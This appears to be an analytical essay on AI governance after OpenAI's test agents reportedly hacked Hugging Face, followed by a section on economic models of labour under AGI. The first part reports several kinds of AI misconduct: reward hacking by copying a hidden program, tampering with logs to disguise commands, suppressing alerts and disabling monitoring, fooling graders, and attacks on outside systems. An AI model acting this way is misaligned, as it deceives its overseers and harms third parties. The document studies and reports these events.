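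OpenAI's later experiments give some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that existing methods would have prevented the incident. When OpenAI ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial coding tool, the model's tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI knew exactly what to look for when it designed the experiments, but they suggest that in July the company mostly failed to use precautions it already had.

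Its training had also made the behaviour more likely. In one training exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program. It instead gained access to the original, copied it and received a high mark, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed old records after the incident.

### What the outside investigators could see

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand documents and publish whatever it concludes. AI has no equivalent agency, so OpenAI chose its own investigators, announcing that it was working with METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI (OpenAI, 2026).

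Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they asked for more data. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The resulting report is 91 pages long, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

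OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. They could not examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI had handled any of the incidents. The report therefore explains in great detail why the agents acted as they did, but not why the company took so long to notice, which a regulator would most want to know.

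OpenAI could also remove any unpublished information except the general terms of the arrangement. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They add that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

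Even with better terms, the evidence was hard to use. There were more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also tried to disguise their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, they succeeded at least once, always on a small scale, in making one command look like another. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed changed the final logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records, but the issue matters because logs are useful to investigators only if the agents can't edit them.

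A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB gets and, if companies refused, a law requiring it for incidents above some level of severity. METR wants something similar. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedy addresses the cause, which could take weeks or months.

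### Suing after the event

State governments moved faster than they usually do with a new technology. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) reports that fifteen states jointly demanded information. California sued on November 16, four months after the break-in.

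California's main claim against OpenAI is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine that covers unreasonable interference with something the whole public has a right to, such as a clear road or clean air. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of testing models is a public nuisance, and that the company misled people about its safety. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

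The case depends heavily on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. The warnings in May and June support this claim. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

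If the argument succeeds, liability law will have coped well with an autonomous system, because the court will have judged the company's precautions without needing to understand the agents' reasoning. That would be harder in a case without warnings, because, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, people's legal responsibility for their machines depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took.

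Liability also gives companies a reason not to monitor their AI systems closely, since monitoring can produce evidence against them and a company that barely monitors can plead ignorance. California's complaint cites OpenAI's announcement in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Companies that discover similar problems may now be less willing to publish them.

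California still does not know how much information it is missing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the break-in one of "80 known incidents". The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld details of the full range of incidents it knew about. No court has yet tested these allegations.

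Courts can take a very long time to resolve claims over harmful products. Santa Clara County in California sued makers of lead paint in 2000. Other cities and counties joined the case, which ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. The lead in old paint did not change during those 19 years, but OpenAI will have replaced the models at issue here many times before a similar lawsuit could end.

### Disclosure by choice

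When OpenAI admitted its part in July, KQED noted that Google, Meta and other developers might have something to report even though they had said nothing. Within two months, four developers had made such disclosures.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a harmful package to a public software library. Meta then confirmed a similar case, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google also confirmed one.

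OpenAI's agents had got past a barrier, whereas people at Anthropic had accidentally left access open. Anthropic's models could still have stopped when they saw signs that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted those signs and pursued their tasks recklessly. It called the behaviour misaligned rather than blaming only the faulty setup. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

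Voluntary reporting worked better here than a sceptic might expect. One company's admission seems to have prompted others to search their own records or publish what they had found. Airlines also rely on voluntary reporting. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots about their own mistakes, and pilots who report promptly get some protection from penalties.

AI developers have no such protection and face no general duty to report, so the public learns about incidents when companies are willing to disclose them. The developer also decides what counts as an incident and how bad it was. Outsiders can find incidents too if they have access. Testers working for the British government reported a case involving a Claude model, separate from Anthropic's four.

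### An audit that outsiders cannot check

Break-ins at least leave traces on somebody else's computers, but outsiders can learn how fast AI is improving AI only from the companies. That speed could determine how long institutions have to prepare for superintelligence.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up too.

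The audit was still useful. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that the report understated the acceleration. An outsider with access thus corrected a company's overly reassuring description of itself within three months.

But readers have to take the correction largely on trust. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would be dangerous if the fears about superintelligence are right. Anthropic also has a financial interest in keeping the same secrets, which are worth a lot of money. Governments have dealt with this conflict elsewhere by sending in inspectors bound to secrecy. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sees commercially sensitive details of nuclear plants that it may not publish. METR has no such official standing and depends on the company's consent.

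Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. The threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document that an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1 under a law passed in 1933, after the Wall Street crash, so existing securities law covered this disclosure about AI safety.

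Crossing the line did not require Anthropic to stop, because it had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute review which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause as they approached certain dangers. In November a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because of the February decision.

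A reasonable defence of such changes is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival, without making anyone safer. But if that is right, it supports limits that bind every company at once. If a company will drop a promise when competitors get close, the promise gives the public very little protection when they need it. The thresholds still have some value as alarms, because they commit a company to saying in advance what would worry it and give critics something definite to hold it to.

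### What the new laws require

Three laws deal specifically with the most capable models.

| | EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose models with very high capabilities, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers that use over 10^26 training operations; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar large developers |
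| Main duties | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents |
| Time to report | Without undue delay | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
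| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

None of the three gave the authorities much power to act on the July break-in. The EU's power to fine developers of such models began about two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. New York's law had not taken effect.

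SB 53 was in force, but it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. According to KQED, the law requires companies to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A report would have gone to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. State senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the law, still considers it strong but thinks more work remains. Boone's account of California's lawsuit mentions public nuisance and misleading promises, but not SB 53.

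Legislators could easily close these gaps without anyone having to understand how a model works internally. They could extend the reporting duty to any unauthorised access to someone else's computers, in testing or in use, and raise the fines. California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for larger companies.

The deeper difficulty is what the laws assume about developers. Reed and colleagues studied British rules on online platforms, data protection and finance as well as the AI Act, and found three assumptions in all of them:

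- The regulated company can identify the risks of its own activities and guard against them.
- People make the decisions and carry them out, so other people can recognise poor performance.
- The company can explain afterwards what went wrong.

The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to write a safety framework both depend on the first assumption. In early July the leaders handling OpenAI's server crash did not know that the agents were communicating, so no risk assessment they signed could have mentioned it. Incident reporting requires less, because someone only has to notice the incident. But California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so it never starts for an incident nobody discovers. Whistleblower protection requires the least. An employee who saw the message board in May did not have to understand the agents to know that they should not have been communicating.

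Other rules rely on people who are poorly placed to understand the AI. A bank that uses an AI agent is responsible to its regulator for what the agent does, but the developer may know of flaws it has not disclosed, and the firm that adapted the model may have introduced others. Reed and colleagues propose extending the rules to these suppliers. They also propose technical limits on what an agent can do, and want regulators to monitor systems as they run, almost certainly with AI of their own, instead of reading reports later.

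They still think the basic tools of regulation are suitable. As a simple interim standard, they propose that an AI system should perform at least as well as a competent person. Doctors could then judge a medical system as they judge one another, but the standard suits only systems whose work people can still judge.

### Where familiar methods seem to hold

European regulators have refused to accept an AI system's autonomy as an excuse. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, and argued that no human had decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues recount that the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because whoever deploys a system and uses its output is responsible for it. The principle held up well, but the regulator applied it only after the scoring had done lasting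 damage to families who had to repay money they did not owe.

Utah is trying to prevent harm from AI prescribing by loosening supervision in stages. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

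This is the staged trust that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and the conditions for it are nearly ideal. Any physician can judge an acne prescription, a bad one does limited harm, and the short list limits what the system can do however capable it becomes. Even 500 patients without a serious error would establish, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 0.6%. That may be good enough for prescribing a skin cream, but not for a system whose rare failures could be catastrophic. The pilot is too new to have produced results, so it is so far evidence only that regulators can design a sensible scheme.

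Software security has been a much larger test this year. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The industry built its system for handling flaws long before AI could find them. Researchers report a flaw privately, the maker issues a fix, and a public catalogue gives the flaw a number. That system has handled twice the usual number of flaws without collapsing, and the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

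Attackers still exploit 1.4% of flaws, but the number of flaws has more than doubled, so the number exploited has too, from under 700 to about 1,400. Attackers will also start exploiting some of this year's flaws only next year. Still, the steady share is evidence against the fear that AI would let attackers exploit nearly every flaw it found.

Fixing software flaws has put companies and maintainers under strain. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Smaller projects have fewer people to do this work. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about. About 4% were therefore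 marked as fixed, though some maintainers may have made repairs without updating the list. Installing fixes in a hurry can also cause problems. The US director of national intelligence blamed the rush for an outage at the National Security Agency in November.

### Learning, or reacting late

Much in this record supports the expectation that institutions will adapt. Hugging Face stopped the intruders by itself, and its business survived. Within six weeks the public had two long reports on the accident, though OpenAI could have described it in a paragraph. Other companies came forward, states began to investigate, and OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, while it rebuilt its safeguards. Early aviation and early medicine did much worse, and more people died before people in those fields learned the same kind of lesson.

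The case for the other reading rests on timing. All of these responses came after the break-in, although OpenAI's staff had seen its components weeks earlier. The August changes did not end the trouble either, since in October OpenAI reported that agents had interfered with its monitoring. That may mean that the problem continued or that the company had become better at finding it. California took four months to file a lawsuit, which is quick for a state, but at its recent rate of growth, METR's measure of the tasks AI can complete would have doubled in that time.

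On balance, the record favours the normal-technology view's explanation of what went wrong. People missed warnings, skipped precautions and wrote a reporting law with a gap in it, and they know how to fix all of these problems. The record gives much less support to the forecast that companies and governments will fix such problems before the next, more capable system arrives. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

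Kapoor and Narayanan observed that these agents were also bad at hiding. OpenAI found many attempts to fool the automated graders but little sign that the agents were trying to evade human reviewers. The agents were so active that they crashed a server, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Even so, their developer didn't work out that the agents were its own until July 20.

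## Economic models of human labour when machines can do every task

Workers could become superfluous in at least three ways. There might be no work for people. There might be work, but at wages too low to live on. Or wages might be adequate while almost all income goes to the owners of machines, so that the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) shrinks towards zero.

Workers could prosper even if labour's share of income fell close to zero, provided the economy grew enough. American workers receive about 60% of national income. If the economy grew tenfold with the same population, 6% of income would match everything they earn now. The claim that human intelligence would have little or no economic value would hold only if people could find no work or earned poverty wages.

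Economists mostly model artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do, including physical ones. A superintelligence with good robots would fit this definition, but one without robots might not.

### Why trade secures a job but not a living wage

Suppose an hour of computing does 100 times as much of task A as a person does in an hour, and 10 times as much of task B. A person who spends an hour on A saves a hundredth of an hour of computing, while an hour on B saves a tenth. So the person should do B, even though the machine is better at both, and an employer will pay at most a tenth of the price of a computing hour for each hour of work. The most the person can earn is $0.20 an hour if computing costs $2 an hour, and $20 if it costs $200.

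This is textbook comparative advantage, so both sides gain from the trade whether the wage is 20 cents or 20 dollars. The person has something useful to do, but the wage depends on the price of computing.

That price could fall or rise. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If task B became cheaper at that rate and a computing hour kept its price, a $20 limit would fall to $1.54 after one year and 12 cents after two. But a computing hour can become more expensive. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier. Better models had made each hour on the chip more valuable.

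Wages in dollars also don't show how much a worker can buy. The person in the example still makes as much of B in an hour as before, and earns roughly what that output is worth. That wage of 20 cents might be decent if AI makes food and housing as cheap as B, but it might not cover a meal if machines compete with people for the land that grows the food. Much of the disagreement between the models below is about what wages will buy.

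Even the job is less secure than the example suggests. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so an employer who would gain by hiring someone at 20 cents cannot legally do so, and that person would have no work instead of a poverty wage. People may also be hard to fit into production designed for machines. Patel expects AI systems to work thousands of times faster than people and to communicate in forms people cannot read. Trammell agreed that a person who did a tenth of such a job could lower the quality or speed of the whole.

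Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, using a model in which firms let AI carry out several consecutive steps without a person in between. Firms weigh the gains from specialising against the cost of coordination, so comparative advantage may not predict who does what. In the example, if handing work to the person and checking it costs more than 20 cents for each hour worked, nobody will hire the person at any wage.

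### Restrepo's economy, in which nobody misses the workers

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo shows how a vanishing share could come about without poverty wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work for some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Restrepo discloses a seat on an advisory council at Anthropic. The argument has five steps:

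1. Some work is a bottleneck, which means that the economy cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science. Other work is supplementary, because growth can continue without more of it. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality and, perhaps, academic economics.
2. Computers eventually do some of all the bottleneck work. If only people produced energy while machines did everything else, the shortage of energy would hold back the whole economy, so it would pay to use computers there too.
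3. From then on, human work adds to what computers produce but no longer limits it. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output = A × (Q + H). Q is the amount of computing available, H is the amount that would replace everybody's work, and A is the output from each unit.
4. A worker earns A times the computing needed to replace that worker. Supplementary work that only people do pays less than this, because otherwise firms would automate it.
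5. Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows.

Suppose that replacing all workers would take 100 units of computing, and that each unit produces $1. If the economy has 100 units of computing, output is $200 and workers earn $100, or half. With 900 units, workers still earn $100, but that is a tenth of output. With 9,900 units, their share is a hundredth, though nobody's pay has fallen.

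Restrepo's real-world figures are far more lopsided. Estimates of the brain's computing power range from about 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at most about 10^28. One estimate of the computing power civilisation could eventually build is 10^54 operations a second. The comparison assumes that a computer needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work, but even if that were wrong by a factor of a billion, labour's share of income would still be negligible.

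Other models give the same result. Trammell writes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that the labour share falls towards zero in every standard model once automation is advanced enough.

More surprisingly, Restrepo concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. In an efficient market, no such move can raise total output, so the wages they give up by leaving must be worth at least as much as what they produce in the zone.

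This argument is strong, but it applies only to workers as a group. Someone whose rare skill commanded a high wage can lose that premium as soon as computers can do the last task that depended on it. If computing is scarce, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually from one task to another. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, firms can automate a task as soon as an algorithm can do it, and wages can jump up or down.

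The argument also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers in a zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of both, and that even if it did not, combined income from wages and land would still rise. People who rent could still be worse off, because they would not receive the income from land.

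### How wages could collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing they require and let machines take over progressively harder ones. Tasks in their model depend on one another, so more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages stay high as long as enough of those tasks remain to keep labour scarce. When too few remain, which can happen before machines can do every task, people compete directly with machines and wages fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

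| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large early wave, then a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

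With the model's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 units to 0.5, a drop of almost two thirds. Someone earning $30 an hour would end up with a little under $11. Wages would then stay there while output grew by 18% a year. Most people would call that a disaster for workers, but the wage would not be below subsistence, at least in a rich country. The numbers are illustrative, and different ones would give a different floor.

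In the last scenario, wages recover because people invest in more machines, which makes the tasks that only humans can do scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18%, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse.

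Wages can therefore rise while the labour share falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrial countries they studied. But in their model, wages peak at a particular labour share and decline if it falls further. Their estimates describe today's economies, so they cannot show what would happen near full automation.

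Two of Korinek and Suh's extensions have opposite effects on wages. In one, production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, which accounts for 10% of the value of output. Wages then peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after about 25 years people are no longer scarcer than machines. In the other, AI speeds up research, and better technology raises everyone's pay, even after wages have collapsed. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but do not combine them in one model.

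Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that the fixed resource wins in the end. Suppose output depends on labour L, capital K and land W:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1.

AI workers count as labour, so AGI increases L enormously. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of n^(−c). If land's share c is 10%, a thousandfold expansion halves wages, and a ten-billionfold expansion cuts them by 90%. Doubling the technology level, A, would cancel the halving. Wages would fall faster if land were harder to replace than this formula assumes.

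A shortage of ordinary capital could lower wages sooner. Suppose labour's exponent is 0.6, capital's is 0.4 and land does not matter. If AI multiplied the effective workforce by ten before anybody built more railways, factories or power lines, wages would fall by about 60%. Barnett thinks this is plausible because computing power, unlike the American railway network, doubles every few years. But AI could also help people build railways.

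In earlier centuries, population growth pushed wages down towards subsistence, but they did not stay below that level for long because people starved and labour became scarcer. If AI workers could run on less energy than a person needs, wages could fall below what keeps a person alive without reducing the supply of labour.

Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, but these odds do not come from the model. Barnett argues that technology must eventually stop improving, because growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. This is a good argument that growth will end, but it gives no reason to expect that to happen this century. The case for wages below subsistence within 20 years therefore rests mainly on a shortage of capital, and the long-run case rests on technological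 limits that might be very far away.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a more recent model, in which automation driven by data can produce explosive growth while wages stagnate in the long run. This result falls between Restrepo's and Barnett's.

### What horses did not have

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, compared people to horses in the early 1980s, before MIRI did. He pointed out that tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them, and Barnett predicts the same for human workers.

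The analogy with horses fails as a prediction about income because many people, unlike horses, own houses, shares and pensions. People can also vote to tax the owners of machines, though they might find it harder to win such taxes once nobody needs their work. In an economy ten times larger, a tax of 6% of income could replace all the wages Americans now earn. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving displaced workers "a small sliver of the rapidly rising output".

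Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as their wages collapsed, because they have other sources of income. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate work and so has an interest in this conclusion. Those other sources may not reach everyone, because many people own very little and a poor country cannot easily tax data centres in a rich one.

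Ownership and taxation can address poverty, but they don't make human work more valuable. A person with shares in a company that makes the machines could live comfortably even if no employer would hire them. The claim about labour could therefore be true even in a world without poverty.

### Paying for a human being

Another difference is that customers sometimes care whether a person served them, whereas farmers did not care what pulled the plough, according to Imas, a Chicago professor who also directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift towards a "relational sector" where the human is part of the product, including teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality.

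A similar shift has happened before. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. As food became cheap, people spent more on other things. Imas cites research that attributes over three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. The sectors Imas has in mind already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

Imas also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% to one made by AI. This shows that some buyers value human origin, but it is much weaker evidence that they would choose a human nurse over a far better machine. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from superhuman medical care because it lacked "the human touch".

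A mild preference for human work could reverse the usual result about the labour share. Trammell imagines people whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can give ten times as much satisfaction, but people eventually have enough of them. If L stays at 1, human work receives 12% of spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

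Trammell does not expect this to happen. People keep inventing new things to buy, so they may never have enough of what machines make. In the interview with Patel, Trammell imagined a medieval Mongolian who assumed that people would one day have all the yogurt, yurts and transport they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People today are vastly richer but still spend almost nothing on singers. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

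Time is also limited. An evening at a concert takes the place of some other entertainment, and if the alternative is good enough, people may skip even a free concert. Spending on other things, such as military competition between countries or research into longer life, could keep growing without limit. The richest people already reinvest most of their wealth instead of spending it on services.

Imas accepts that labour's share may fall and claims only that the relational sector will remain substantial. Trammell's argument about the share is stronger, since new products have absorbed growing incomes for centuries. But a small share of a very large economy could still provide good wages, so the jobs Imas describes could exist even if Trammell is right.

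These jobs would do little to refute the labour claim, though, because that claim is about human intelligence. A customer who pays extra for a human waiter is paying for company or status, and would do so even if the waiter were no cleverer than the machine in the kitchen. Some teachers and therapists would still need to think well, but if machines gave better advice, people would be paying them extra for being human.

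### Tasks that machines cannot do

Bottlenecks are a more direct challenge to the labour claim. In some work, one bad component ruins the whole product, as when a faulty seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that automating part of such a job can raise pay for the remaining tasks. If AI takes over nine of a worker's ten equally long tasks, the worker can spend all day on the tenth and do up to ten times as much of it. Pay can then rise if customers want the extra output.

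In a mathematical model, a single essential task that machines can never do could protect workers forever. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, can be very hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that one essential physical task always requires people. If physical work as a whole accounts for a fifth of the value of output, then under the paper's assumptions people keep a fifth of all income however much computing there is, and their wages grow as fast as the economy.

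So Restrepo's vanishing labour share depends on the assumption that machines can do every essential task at a finite cost, while the opposite result requires at least one essential task that they never can. The historical evidence favours Restrepo's assumption. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that within individual tasks, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. To remain a bottleneck, a task would have to withstand that trend permanently, and a superintelligence could presumably design better robots.

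Bottlenecks are much better evidence about the next few years than about an economy in which machines can do every task. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after the great majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output, have been automated. Until then, workers in the remaining weak links could do very well.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, show how uneven that period could be. Their model runs to 2030 and leaves out rapid progress in robotics. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Wages for office, sales, professional and managerial work are 11.5% lower than without AI, and nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed. Wages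 for everyone else, such as electricians and builders, are 34% higher.

Workers' total pay barely changes, since 45% of an economy 32% larger is about the same as 60% of the original. Almost all of the gain goes to the owners of capital, while income shifts from people who work mainly with their heads to those who do other work. In the narrow sense, this partly supports the labour claim, because human intelligence loses value while human labour as a whole does not. Korinek and colleagues, whose work the Anthropic Institute published, attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

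### Whether people would work at controlling AI

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over much physical labour and many people came to work at running them. Control could also be a bottleneck, since supervisors would be in great demand if AI systems were useless without human supervision.

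*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) develops this idea in reply to Restrepo. It mainly argues that the cost of having people verify AI's work, not the cost of automation, limits growth. Without enough verification, AI agents produce work that seems valuable but is not, and the damage accumulates. The paper says people "will indeed be missed" because they are needed to set goals, check results and take on liability.

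The number of such jobs would depend on how many agents one person could supervise. Epoch AI estimates that the memory on AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on the leading models. With one supervisor for every hundred agents, between 330,000 and 1.7 million people would be on duty at any moment. That would be a sizeable profession but far too small to employ everyone who now does cognitive work. If the number of agents kept growing and the ratio stayed the same, supervisors would eventually become scarce and expensive, which would give companies a strong incentive to automate supervision too.

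If AI also becomes better than people at controlling AI, checking becomes a task like any other, and a human checker can earn no more than an AI checker costs. Something like this has already begun. Chen and colleagues' agents corrected known faults in AI models better than experienced safety researchers did, at a fraction of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using AI to monitor AI, which is sensible as a safety measure but makes their prediction about jobs less likely to stay true.

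A human checker who is less able than the AI could still be worth paying for their independence, as long as AI cannot be trusted to check other AI and people can still follow what it does. A growing capability gap would make AI harder to follow, even if AI still could not be trusted to check other AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can expect these checking jobs to last because they expect people with good tools to keep up. Anyone who accepts that superintelligent AI could not be governed like ordinary technologies has little reason to expect the jobs to last, because overseers add little value by watching a system they cannot control.

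Specifying what AI should do may remain human work for longer. Jones writes that computers can invert matrices at lightning speed, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Even a superintelligence might have to ask people what they want. But people aren't paid to say what they want for themselves; a diner, for example, pays for the meal he orders. People earn money from specification when they do it for others, as an architect does when turning a family's vague wishes into a plan, and a superintelligence would probably be good at that too.

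The remaining reason to employ people is responsibility. A company pays its lawyers partly so that it has somebody to blame, and the law can require a human judge or a human signature no matter how good the machine is. Trammell thinks such protections are transitional, because political systems run by AI would outcompete the rest if they worked much better. Imas also expects jobs monitoring AI to be temporary.

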